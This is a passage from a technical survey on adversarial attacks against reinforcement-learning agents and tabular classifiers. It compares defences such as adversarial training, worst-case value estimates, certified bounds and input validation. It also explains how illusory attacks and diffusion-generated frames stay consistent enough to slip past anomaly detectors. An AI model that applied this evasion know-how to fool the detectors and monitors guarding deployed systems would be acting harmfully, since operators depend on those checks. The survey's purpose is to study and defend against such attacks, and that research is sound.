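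The next table gives clean and attacked returns for four Atari games. The attack is ten steps of PGD with an L-infinity budget of 1/255, which is one intensity level in an 8-bit image. Unlike a change of 0.001, the budget in Huang and colleagues' tests, a change of this size is preserved when the frame is saved in 8-bit form.

| Game | No defence | Adversarial training | Penalty, PGD search | Penalty, convex relaxation | Actions certified |
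|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 10 / −21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 34 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 34 / 24 | 30 / 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,126 / 9 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,235 / 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 45,534 / 0 | 22,944 / 14 | 34,032 / 20,402 | 44,638 / 44,732 | 47.5% |

For the agents trained with convex relaxation, the last column gives the share of actions that the relaxation proves no attack within the budget can change. Fifty steps of PGD did no more damage to these agents than ten. Adversarial training with attacks on half of the frames lowered the clean score in every game and gave almost no protection.

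Smoothness protects an agent less well against an attacker who plans ahead. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, tested the PPO version on Walker with an L-infinity budget of 0.05. Its reward was 4,323 without an attack and at least 4,097 under random noise and three gradient-based attacks, but only 293 and 281 under two learned adversaries. When the same two kinds of adversary were trained with a different algorithm, the agent's reward was 4,101 and 3,967, so testing against only those adversaries would have made it look robust.

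### Training against an opponent that plans

Alternating training, which the 2021 paper on learned adversaries introduced, lets the agent practise against a planning attacker:

1. Freeze the policy and train an adversary to lower its return.
2. Freeze the adversary and train the policy to raise its return under that attack.
3. Go back to step 1 with the improved policy.

In the robot example, the first adversary shows the floor everywhere, so the robot goes right twice and falls. Training against this adversary teaches it to hold when it sees the floor, which earns 10 starting from the bench. The next adversary shows the stairs at the bench, so the robot keeps bumping into the wall and earns 5. It then learns to hold when it sees the stairs as well. The robot now holds whatever it sees, so no false observation can lower its reward. It loses no reward by always holding if every episode starts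 at the bench, but if an episode starts on the stairs, it stays there and earns 5 instead of 10.

Nakanishi and colleagues describe an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. In fog, it should take the wide one. A smoothness penalty only makes the agent's current choice steadier, while an adversary that pushes it off the narrow bridge during training gives it an incentive to switch to the wide one.

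Alternating between training the agent and training the adversary takes about twice as many simulator steps as training the agent alone, because the adversary needs its own episodes. Training can also fail to converge, because each policy adapts to a version of the other that then changes.

### Estimating the worst case directly

Worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR), a 2022 method, dispenses with the adversary. It trains a second value estimate that assumes the worst at every later step:

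$$Q_w(s,a) = E\Big[r + \gamma \min_{a'\in\Omega(s')} Q_w(s',a')\Big]$$

Ω(s′) is the set of actions that some allowed observation could make the policy take in the next state, s′. The robot's original policy takes each of the three actions in response to some display, so Ω always contains all three.

| Action at the bench | Ordinary Q | Worst-case Q |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 10 | 1.72 |
| Left | 9.5 | 1.22 |
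| Right, to the stairs | 9.8 | 0.8 |

Going right has a higher ordinary value than going left, but a lower worst-case value. WocaR trains the policy on a mixture of both value estimates to avoid losing too much return when there is no attack.

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, apply the same idea to attacks on actions. Here Ω is easy to describe because the attacker can shift the chosen action by at most ε. They prove that repeating the update converges to the policy's true value under its strongest attacker. They also found that the gradients from the two value estimates can conflict, and in that case they remove from each gradient the part that opposes the other.

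For attacks on observations, the set Ω of actions an attacker can cause depends on the whole network, and convex relaxation gives only a set that is guaranteed to contain Ω. If that set includes actions no attacker could cause, the agent becomes more cautious than it needs to be.

### Choosing among several policies

All of these methods produce a single policy for use with or without an attack. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) instead trains a small set of policies, none of which is worse than another in every situation, and chooses among them during use based on the returns they earn.

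In the three-state circle, the ordinary best policy had a return of 100 without an attack and 0 under attack, while the coin-toss policy had a return of 50 either way. A defender who prepares only for the worst case always uses the coin-toss policy and loses half of the possible return when there is no attack. A defender who keeps both policies can try each for a few episodes and settle on whichever does better. This requires many episodes, returns that the defender can see, and an attacker who doesn't keep switching between attacking and waiting. Questionnaires don't meet these conditions well, because each patient fills one in only once and the true outcome may not be known for years.

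### Learning from stored experience

PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns only from episodes produced by its current policy. Off-policy algorithms reuse old experience and need fewer simulator steps, but they are poorly suited to alternating training because the stored episodes come from outdated agents.

Nakanishi and colleagues avoid the problem by noting that the adversary's value is the agent's value with the sign reversed. The agent's own estimates therefore show which observation would hurt it most. They also soften the adversary, so that it prefers damaging observations but doesn't always choose the worst:

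$$\nu(\hat s\mid s) \propto p(\hat s\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(-V(s,\hat s)/\alpha\big)$$

V(s, ŝ) is the value of being in s and acting on ŝ, p is the starting distribution over allowed observations, and α controls the softness. When the robot is at the bench, the worst-case values of showing it the true observation, the stairs and the floor are 1.72, 1.22 and 0.8, respectively. If p is uniform and α is 0.5, the adversary shows them 10%, 27% and 63% of the time. The agent still gets some true observations, so it can learn what reward good behaviour brings. This version is called VALT-SOFT. With a fixed probability, VALT-EPS shows the worst observation it can find, and otherwise it shows a random one within the budget.

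The table gives the clean return, followed by the lowest average return under any of eight attacks: random noise, three gradient-based attacks and four learned adversaries. SAC is soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. The L-infinity budget is listed after each task name.

| Method | HalfCheetah, 0.15 | Hopper, 0.075 | Walker, 0.05 | Ant, 0.15 |
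|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,917 / −128 | 3,018 / 871 | 3,895 / 540 | 5,628 / −404 |
| PPO, smoothness | 5,613 / 2,839 | 3,617 / 1,528 | 4,323 / 281 | 5,543 / 3,196 |
| PPO, alternating | 5,082 / 3,504 | 3,484 / 1,806 | 3,948 / 2,359 | 5,433 / 2,408 |
| PPO, WocaR | 4,388 / 1,566 | 3,689 / 1,575 | 4,579 / 3,791 | 5,501 / −637 |
| SAC | 10,985 / −51 | 3,199 / 2,979 | 5,866 / 337 | 6,583 / −1,953 |
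| SAC, smoothness | 6,350 / 2,026 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 6,790 / 68 |
| VALT-EPS | 6,027 / 4,647 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 6,332 / 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 5,881 / 3,584 | 3,228 / 2,986 | 5,604 / 4,981 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

No method is best on every task. VALT-EPS is best on HalfCheetah and Hopper, SAC with the smoothness penalty on Walker, and PPO with the same penalty on Ant. The underlying algorithm can matter more than the defence. On Hopper, undefended SAC scored 2,979 under its worst attack, well above every defended PPO agent. The VALT agents needed far fewer simulator steps, with 1 million on HalfCheetah compared with 5 million for PPO and 10 million for alternating training.

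Small differences in the table mean little. Each entry comes from twenty episodes of one agent, the median performer among several training runs, and some of the worst-case scores vary widely. For example, VALT-EPS's score of 3,442 on Walker has a standard deviation of 2,428. Most of the alternating and VALT agents also used the smoothness penalty, so the rows don't cleanly isolate the effect of each technique.

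VALT-EPS's lowest score on HalfCheetah came from PGD aimed at the agent's own Q function, which did more damage than any of the four learned adversaries. In theory, a learned adversary should be at least as strong, so these four had probably not learned to attack as well as they could.

Robust training sharply reduced SAC's reward without an attack on HalfCheetah, from 10,985 with no defense to 6,350 with the smoothness penalty. On Ant, VALT-SOFT's training broke down when the agent saw only adversarial observations. An even mix of unaltered and adversarial observations generally worked best.

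### Attacks that leave something to learn

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* limits how much a training attack can reduce the best return a policy could achieve. For each state and action, it compares the best possible return without an attack to the best possible return under the strongest attack. A training attack is acceptable if a policy adapted to it could still recover at least a share α of the gap between these returns. If the two returns are 10 and 2 and α is 0.6, the adapted policy must be able to achieve a return of at least 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8. Any attack is acceptable at α = 0, while at α = 1 an attack may not lower the best achievable return at all.

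The best possible returns in a large task are unknown, so the method estimates them with a slowly updated copy of the agent. A neural network predicts the return for each attack strength. At every step, the method checks 40 strengths, finds the largest that still preserves enough return, and draws the strength it uses at random, usually below that level. The attack is therefore weaker on the bridge than on open ground.

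The published tests use HalfCheetah and start from a trained SAC agent. The attacker moves each observation by up to an L2 distance of 0.3, in the direction that most lowers the estimated value of the agent's action. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength did well at that strength but poorly at much weaker or stronger ones. Training at random strengths protected agents over a wider range of attacks. An agent trained with α = 0.6 outperformed both groups at every attack strength tested and kept a higher clean return.

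This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one task and three training runs. The budget is also modest. The attackers in the previous table could move all 17 of HalfCheetah's inputs by 0.15, an L2 change of about 0.62 if the inputs have the same scale. The tests don't include a comparison with smoothness penalties or alternating training.

### Agents with safety costs

Constrained reinforcement learning assigns a cost to each step, for example when the agent crosses a safety boundary, and requires the expected total cost to stay below a threshold. An attacker can then harm the system without reducing the reward. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains constrained agents against perturbations that build up over time.

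TCRL estimates the worst-case cost with the same kind of update as WocaR, except that it takes the maximum cost over the actions an attacker could cause. (The printed training target takes the minimum, which would estimate the best case and is presumably a misprint.) TCRL also penalises rewards that are predictable from one step to the next and sudden changes in how much rewards vary, on the theory that this makes past rewards harder for an attacker to exploit.

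TCRL restricts the attacker less than *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, which fixes how much the perturbation can change between steps. In TCRL, the allowed change grows after each step by a multiple of the size of the last perturbation. Suppose the perturbation can never exceed 0.1 in size, the allowed change starts at 0.02 and the multiple is 0.5. If the attacker pushes as hard as it can, the allowed change passes 0.2 by the sixth step. The perturbation can then go from −0.1 to 0.1 in one step, so the coupling no longer restricts the attacker.

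In the Ball-Run task, a ball earns reward for moving fast between two safety boundaries. The table lists reward first, then cost. The max-cost attack treats each step separately.

| Training | No attack | Max-cost attack | Temporally coupled attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1,132 / 4.6 | 1,209 / 10.6 | 1,058 / 241.5 |
| Against the max-cost attack | 1,008 / 0 | 1,155 / 4.6 | 962 / 29.3 |
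| TCRL | 1,032 / 0 | 1,155 / 6.6 | 1,155 / 1.6 |

TCRL has by far the lowest cost under the temporally coupled attack, but its reward also rises, from 1,032 to 1,155. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the agent's caution in normal conditions, which they say helps it under attack. A simpler explanation is that the attack failed. It was designed to lower the reward and raise the cost, with more weight on the reward, and by that standard leaving the observations unchanged would have worked better on this task and the other three.

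The max-cost attack raised TCRL's cost more than the temporally coupled attack did on every task, although only the temporally coupled attack is described as worst-case. Agents trained against the max-cost attack also had lower costs under that attack than TCRL did. The results show that TCRL resists one particular attacker. An adversary trained from scratch against the finished TCRL agent would be a better test.

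### Plausible changes outside the budget

Nearly all of these defences protect against small changes to each input value, but many plausible changes are larger than that. A human player would hardly notice if Pong's picture got 5% brighter or the camera shifted by one pixel. Yet the brightening moves a pixel with value 0.6 by 0.03, almost eight times the budget of 1/255, and the shift may change values along the edge of the ball by nearly the whole range.

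*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tested agents on image changes that required no access to the policy's parameters, including altered brightness and contrast, blurring, rotation and small shifts. Agents from leading adversarial training methods were less robust to these changes than agents with ordinary training, although adversarial training had protected them against perturbations within its budget.

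*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* studies the same weakness from the attacker's side. It starts from the observation that norm-bounded noise barely changes what an image shows, even with a fairly large budget. In Pong, for example, faint noise doesn't move the ball, so an agent can resist the noise by learning to ignore it. The attack instead uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise, to create realistic frames that show a different situation and follow naturally from the earlier ones.

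The attack defeated the existing defences tested, including the most sophisticated. A smooth policy offers little help, because the agent should act differently when the ball is somewhere else. Retraining on false frames also has limits, because a false frame can be identical to a true frame that requires the opposite action. The agent then needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as its memory of earlier frames.

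### Certified bounds

A certified bound covers every attack within its budget, whereas testing can show only that known attacks fail. One kind of bound, computed by convex relaxation, proves that an agent's action can't change. In Pong, this method certified every action during the test games at a budget of 1/255. If no action changes, the game unfolds as it would have without the attack, so the return doesn't change either.

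This calculation fails if some actions lack a proof that the perturbation cannot change them, because a single different action can lead to states the calculation does not cover. In RoadRunner, 52.5% of actions lacked such a proof. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues considered a certified return impossible for most tasks.

Randomised smoothing gets round the difficulty by adding noise deliberately. Before each decision, the system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the observation, and the policy acts on the result. Consider an attacker who can move one observation by ε. The noisy versions of the true and altered observations form two overlapping clouds. The total variation distance between them is

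$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Everything that happens afterwards depends on the noisy observation, so the attack can't change the probability of any outcome by more than this distance. The bound needs no knowledge of the network or the environment.

For example, suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of noisy episodes, σ is 0.2 and ε is 0.1. The distance is 0.20, so the agent must still succeed at least 75% of the time under attack. A sharper calculation, based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, raises the guarantee to Φ(1.645 − ε/σ), or 87%. If ε rises to 0.4, the simple bound drops to 27% and the sharper one to 36%. In practice, researchers estimate the 95% from a finite number of episodes, so they subtract a margin for error, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

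Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend such bounds to users who dislike variable returns. They score a policy with return X by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log E\big[e^{\beta X}\big]$$

where a negative β penalises variation. A policy that always earns 5 scores 5. One that earns 0 or 10 with equal chances has the same average, but with β = −0.2 it scores only 2.83.

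They trained agents with different values of β and compared their certified bounds on two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole, and on a machine maintenance problem. Moderately risk-averse training generally gave higher bounds than ordinary training, especially for larger budgets, even when the final evaluation ignored variation. In the landing task under that evaluation, the bounds rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8.

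The maintenance problem suggests why. A cautious policy repairs the machine when it is less worn, so a small error in the wear reading is less likely to change its decision. An extremely cautious policy repairs so early that the extra cost outweighs the benefit.

These guarantees weaken as the budget grows. Li and colleagues used noise with σ = 0.05 in the landing task and considered budgets between 0 and 1. The total variation distance reaches 95% at a budget of 0.2, so over most of that range the bound depends almost entirely on the agent's worst episodes. Risk-averse training improves those episodes, which may explain why it helped most at larger budgets. The experiments compare the bounds only with each other, not with returns under an actual attack, so they don't show how much the bounds overstate the danger.

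Li and colleagues' derivation also assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation. Earlier work by Kumar and colleagues, which they build on, gives this some support by showing that, for average returns and an L2 budget shared across the episode, the worst-case attacker uses the whole budget at the start. Li and colleagues do not prove that the assumption carries over to their risk-averse score.

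A budget for the whole episode is also much smaller than it may look. The attackers in the HalfCheetah tests could move all 17 inputs by 0.15 at every step, which adds up to an L2 distance of about 19.6 over 1,000 steps. A certificate for a total L2 distance of 1 and a good score under those attacks are therefore evidence of robustness to very different attackers.

A certified bound over a distance ball holds for every input in the ball, feasible or not. It is therefore valid for the feasible inputs there but often pessimistic, since much of the reduction in the guarantee may come from observations that could never occur. It does not cover plausible changes outside the ball, such as a shifted camera or a realistic false frame.

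If yes/no answers are stored as 0 and 1, one lie changes the input by 1. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.2, the total variation distance between the two noisy answers is 98.8%, so the guarantee is practically worthless. Raising σ to 1 lowers the distance to 38%, but a policy that reads any value above 0.5 as "yes" would misread 31% of honest answers.

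## Input validation and attack detection

Input validation protects a policy without changing its parameters. A bank that takes loan applications online might check them in four stages:

1. The software checks types and ranges. An account count of 3.4 fails, and so does a device that is 0.9 Android and 0.1 iPhone.
2. It checks relations between fields. Nobody has 12 open accounts out of 10 in total, and the monthly instalment has to match the amount, interest rate and term.
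3. It scores how unusual the record is. Suppose applicants who earn 40,000 a year ask for 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 4,000. A request for 30,000 breaks no rule, but it is five standard deviations above the average.
4. It rejects a suspicious record, repairs it or sends it to a person.

Repairing an inconsistent record is risky because it can complete the attack. In the earlier loan example, an attacker cut the interest rate and left the instalment unchanged. A validator that recalculates the instalment from the false rate makes the record satisfy the formula, as CAPGD does during its search. If the bank sets the rate, it should instead restore the rate from its own records.

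A validator that enforces the rules limits the attacker to feasible records. The table shows how much this would have helped in the tests of Simonetto and colleagues. The Papernot attack, an older method, ignores the rules.

| Model and attack | Fooled the model | Fooled it with a feasible record |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet network, PGD | 100% | 0% |
| Botnet network, MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% |
| Malware forest, Papernot | 51.99% | 0% |
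| Malware forest, MoEvA2 | 100% | 39.30% |
| Phishing forest, Papernot | 11.25% | 8.50% |
| Phishing forest, MoEvA2 | 32.06% | 31.89% |

On botnet traffic, a perfect rule checker would have stopped every PGD record and none of MoEvA2's.

The last column slightly overstates the validator's effectiveness, because it also requires the record to stay within the distance budget. A real validator can't check that, since it doesn't have the original record. For the same reason, it can check that the 19 immutable loan fields are unchanged only if the lender keeps its own copy of them.

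Validators also reject genuine inputs. The preferred rule sets that Ben-Tov and colleagues mined from data rejected 4.6% of genuine records about web pages, 11.7% of those about bank customers and 15.3% of those about incomes. For the bank data, using the 100 best-ranked rules instead of the preferred 5,000 raised acceptance of genuine records to 99.1% but cut detection of deliberately corrupted ones from 75.1% to 7.1%.

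### What false alarms cost

Suppose attackers tamper with 1 record in 1,000, and a validator flags 90% of tampered records and 2% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 records, it flags 90 of the 100 tampered ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only 90 of its 2,088 alarms (4.3%) are real.

If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, finding the 90 falsified records takes 174 hours. If the bank rejects flagged records automatically, it turns away 22 honest applicants for every attacker it stops. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real.

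A second check on the flagged records helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, it would leave 81 real alarms and about 40 false ones, so two in three would be real. But two statistical scores computed from the same form are rarely independent, because an honest applicant with unusual finances gets unusual scores on both, so the second check needs different information, such as a payslip.

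False alarms also accumulate over a sequence. If a questionnaire checks each of eight answers separately and each check wrongly flags 2% of honest answers, about 15% of honest patients trigger at least one alarm.

### Adding rules that an attacker must satisfy

A defender can also invent new rules. Simonetto and colleagues did this by adding fields that are 1 when exactly one of two other fields is above its average. Suppose the average loan request is 14,000 and the average income is 70,000. For an applicant who asks for 15,000 and earns 60,000, the added field is 1. If an attacker lowers the request to 13,000, the added field must change to 0.

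They paired only the most important fields that the attacker can change, and capped the pairs at a quarter of the number of original fields. On the most natural reading of their formula, this adds 10 fields to the 47-field loan data and 171 to the 756-field botnet data. The "exactly one" operation isn't differentiable, so a gradient attack can't get a direction from it.

The table gives MoEvA2's success rate. Retraining the loan network used about three times as many adversarial examples as in the earlier comparison, to match the combined defence.

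| Model | No defence | Retraining | Added fields | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan network | 97.48% | 82.00% | 80.43% | about 77% |
| Loan forest | 41.51% | 3.90% | 19.73% | 0.77% |
| Botnet forest | 5.41% | 4.67% | 6.63% | 4.67% |
| Malware forest | 39.30% | 37.69% | 28.52% | 28.98% |
| Phishing forest | 31.89% | 22.14% | 20.99% | 15.94% |

These results already assume an attacker who knows the added fields and their rules, but knowing the rules isn't the same as exploiting how the fields are computed. The bank's software can calculate every added field from the original ones, so a real applicant never fills them in, and they always agree with the rest of the application. The new rules therefore don't exclude any application that an applicant could otherwise submit. They only make the attacker's search harder, because the model's score jumps when a field crosses its average.

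An attacker who understood this would search over the original fields alone and recalculate the added ones for each candidate. MoEvA2 doesn't do this. Its mutations enforce only the rules about single fields, and a penalty steers the search towards satisfying the rules that relate fields to each other. On the defended loan network, it still fooled the model on 93.33% of the loans, but it did so while satisfying the rules on only 80.43%. Without the defence, the gap was about two points. Part of the protection therefore probably comes from mismatched added fields, which a better search would avoid. The botnet result most needs a retest, because the attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero on a network where it had to keep many added fields consistent.

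Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest adding fields computed by arithmetic too complicated for mined rules to express. This would hinder an attacker who alters stored records and has to guess the rules from data, but not one who fills in the form.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Unlike a rule checker, an outlier score can reject a feasible record that looks wrong. Many similar detectors have been tried on images, with mostly discouraging results. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), by Carlini and Wagner, bypassed all ten detectors it tested. Many failed even against an attacker who didn't know about the detector. The properties they relied on to distinguish adversarial examples from natural images turned out not to be intrinsic to adversarial examples.

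*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to expect this. A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each altered version within ε. Rejecting the unaltered x counts as an error, so a detector can't succeed by rejecting everything.

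Any such detector can be turned into an ordinary classifier that is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of the input for something that the detector accepts, and use its label.
3. If the search finds nothing, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to x̂, and the detector rejects x̂. The search for an accepted input within ε/2 of x̂ must succeed, because x is one. Any input it finds is therefore within ε of x. The detector rejects every misclassified input that close to x, so the label of the input found is correct.

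For example, suppose low-risk patients have a score of 0.2, high-risk patients have a score of 0.8, and the detector accepts only scores within 0.05 of one of these. The detector is robust at ε = 0.5 because it still rejects the score if an attacker moves it from 0.8 to 0.3. The classifier is robust at ε = 0.25. If an attacker moves the score from 0.8 to 0.55, the classifier searches from 0.30 to 0.80 and finds accepted scores only near 0.8, so it still labels the patient high-risk. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

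The reverse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 gives a detector that is robust at ε, which rejects any input within ε/2 of another input that the classifier labels differently. However, the detector's accuracy on unaltered inputs is only guaranteed to match the classifier's robust accuracy.

Both constructions need a search that is intractable for a large neural network, so they are useful only for checking published claims. They need no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, not of computation, limits today's robust classifiers. A detector that implies a far better classifier than anyone has built is therefore suspect. He applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 implied classifiers much better than the best at the time. The table shows five of those 12 and one detector that passed. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10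 small photographs and ImageNet larger ones.

| Data and detector's budget | Claimed robust accuracy of the detector | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Most of these detectors were tested only against fixed attacks, not attacks designed to evade them, and researchers later broke several. One MNIST detector was tested against adaptive attacks with an L2 budget of 8.9. That is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could turn one digit into another. The reported robustness must therefore have come from a weak attack.

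Results for certified defences, which weak attacks can't inflate, closely match the theory. One certified classifier was provably correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 images under perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

The proof works for any true distance, and it still holds when attacks are restricted to feasible records. The original record is feasible, so the search can consider only feasible records and still find one that the detector accepts. The proof fails when a feature can change in only one direction. If a botnet operator can raise a connection count but not lower it, the search may find a record with a lower count than the original. No attacker could have turned the original into that record, so the detector's guarantee doesn't cover it. Costs that differ by direction cause the same problem. Tramèr's example of a case outside the proof is an adversarial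 patch, a sticker-like change to part of an image, whose size isn't a true distance. Detection might therefore be easier than classification in some tabular domains, but the argument doesn't show that it is.

### Checking observations against actions

A policy's input can be checked against its last action, a source of evidence that a classifier lacks. If a car turns left and the camera shows the view expected after a right turn, something is wrong even if the image itself looks flawless.

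In the earlier example of a robot next to a staircase, the step-by-step attacker shows the robot the stairs while it is at the bench. The robot goes left, which from the stairs would take it back to the bench. The attacker then shows the stairs again, and a checker with a model of the robot's transitions raises an alarm at this second observation.

The planning attacker shows the robot the floor, and the robot goes right. Every action on the floor leaves the robot there, so seeing the floor again is consistent with the first observation. The robot then falls without having seen an impossible sequence, so this stronger attack is not easy to detect, unlike the weaker one.

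Two clues to the attack remain. If every episode starts at the bench, the first observation is impossible. The robot also earned 0.8 for its first move, although moves on the floor earn nothing. This second clue helps only if the robot can measure its reward while working.

Real environments need a learned model instead of a transition table. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, 2017) trained a network to predict the next frame of a game from the previous frames and the agent's actions. The policy processes both the observed and predicted frames, and a large difference between the resulting action distributions signals an attack. The agent can then act on the predicted frame instead. On five Atari games, this compared favourably with baseline methods, both at detecting attacks and at earning reward during them. The method assumes that a perturbation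 aimed at the policy won't also mislead the frame predictor, but an adaptive attacker would try to mislead both.

Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, also combine a detector with a repair step, for simulated control tasks. They report results comparable with adversarial training against four known attacks. Their method needs no experience of an environment under attack, so it avoids the training collapses that adversarial training can cause.

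### Attacks that keep the sequence consistent

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, ask how much damage an attacker can do without leaving evidence in the observations. Their attacker ν minimises the agent's return R, subject to a limit on detectability:

$$\min_{\nu} E[R]\quad \text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu)\le \kappa$$

Here ρ is the distribution over whole sequences of observations and actions without an attack, and ρ_ν is the distribution under attack. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The paper calls the limit ε, but this report uses κ to avoid confusion with the perturbation budget. When κ = 0, the attack is a perfect illusory attack, and no test of the observations can do better than guessing.

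Their smallest example has one decision. The environment starts in state 1 a third of the time and in state 2 otherwise, and the agent has to pick the action that suits the state. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the average return from 1 to 0, but the agent then sees state 1 two-thirds of the time. The divergence between the attacked and normal observations is about 0.23, so an observer's log-odds that something is wrong grow by about that much per episode, and the odds reach 20 to 1 after about 13 episodes.

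A perfect illusory attacker always lies in state 1 and lies half the time in state 2. The agent still observes state 1 a third of the time, so even thousands of episodes would not reveal the attack. The agent's return is 1/6, which fits rewards of 2 for the right action in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2. Staying undetectable therefore makes the attack slightly less damaging.

In longer tasks, the attacker has to keep the false observations consistent over time. In CartPole, for example, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The attacker first shows the agent the mirror image of the true starting position, which is just as likely as the true one. It then ignores the real cart and shows a simulated one that responds correctly to each of the agent's actions. The agent sees itself balancing the pole while the real pole falls. This attack needs no training, but it requires an accurate simulator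 and complete control of the observations.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained illusory attackers by reinforcement learning. The training penalises any observation that differs from what the previous observation and action would lead to, and raises the penalty while the attack is still too easy to detect. They tested both kinds of attack against a detector trained on normal episodes. The detector adds up anomaly scores over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, which was set to flag about 3% of normal episodes.

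Each cell gives the agent's average reward and the share of episodes the detector flagged. The ordinary attack is a learned SA-MDP adversary with an L2 budget of 0.2 per step. The trained illusory attack had the same budget, and the perfect illusory attack had a budget of 1.

| Task | No attack | Ordinary attack | Trained illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 / 3.2% | −1,387 / 100% | −980 / 3.6% | −1,205 / 3.0% |
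| CartPole | 500 / 3.2% | 9 / 100% | 11 / 3.7% | 30 / 3.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 / 3.1% | −1,644 / 100% | −241 / 0% | 6 / 2.9% |
| Hopper | 958 / 2.8% | −762 / 95.6% | −261 / 1.6% | 679 / 3.1% |

The detector works very well against the ordinary attack. That is very useful at this budget, because randomised smoothing and alternating training improved the agents' results under attack by only 15% and 8% on average. The detector is useless against illusory attacks, but the need for consistency reduces the damage they do. The reduction was clearest on Hopper, where the perfect illusory attack left the agent with about 70% of its reward, and there was hardly any on CartPole.

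The 0% detection rate on HalfCheetah is odd because the detector flagged 3.1% of normal episodes. The trained attack apparently makes sequences look more regular than real ones. A detector that also flagged unusually regular episodes might catch it, at least until the attacker trained against that detector. It could not distinguish a perfect illusory attack from normal episodes, because the two have the same distribution of sequences.

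When Franzmeyer and colleagues rank attacks after detection, they count every detected attack as doing no harm. This assumes that the agent can respond safely to an alarm, which isn't always true. A lender can hold an application for a day, but a car on a motorway can't wait while someone investigates its camera. An attacker who wants the car to stop could also set off the alarm on purpose.

Human review didn't help against the trained illusory attack in a small study either. Ten graduate students watched short clips of Pendulum and CartPole and marked those that looked different from an introductory video. They marked more than 80% of the clips under ordinary attacks, 32.4% of those under the illusory attack and 34.2% of those with no attack. The study had too few participants, and its ten-frame CartPole clips were too short, to establish that the last two rates are equal. Human review can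 also be noisy, since the students marked about a third of the clips of normal behaviour.

### Information the attacker doesn't control

If an attacker controls every observation and can simulate the environment, better statistical tests won't detect a perfect illusory attack. An earlier version of the work, *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures*, concludes that agents must seek "realism feedback", information about whether their observations are real. Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend hardening the observation channels as well as building better detectors.

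Even occasional trustworthy readings can help. Suppose a sensor that the attacker can't reach gives the robot its true location at every second step. The attacker can still send the robot to the stairs, but the robot then sees the stairs and goes back to the bench. The attacker's best option is now to make it bump into the wall at every other step. With the same policy, the robot's worst-case return rises from 0.8 to about 7.4, compared with 10 without an attack. A true reading every third step would come too late, because the fall takes two false observations in a row.

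If a patient answers every question as a healthy cousin would, the result is close to a perfect illusory attack. A real person could have given all of the answers, so each one is feasible and they agree with each other. Only outside information, such as a pharmacy record, can contradict them.

Another proposed defense is to purify observations by replacing each one with a likely true state. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) trains a diffusion model on states from runs without an attack. The method adds a little noise to each observation and denoises it with the model for a few steps. It repeats this to get a set of candidate states, because several true states could produce the same false observation. The agent then chooses its action pessimistically over the whole set. The computation needed to train the model and sample from it before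 each action makes the method less suitable for real-time decisions.

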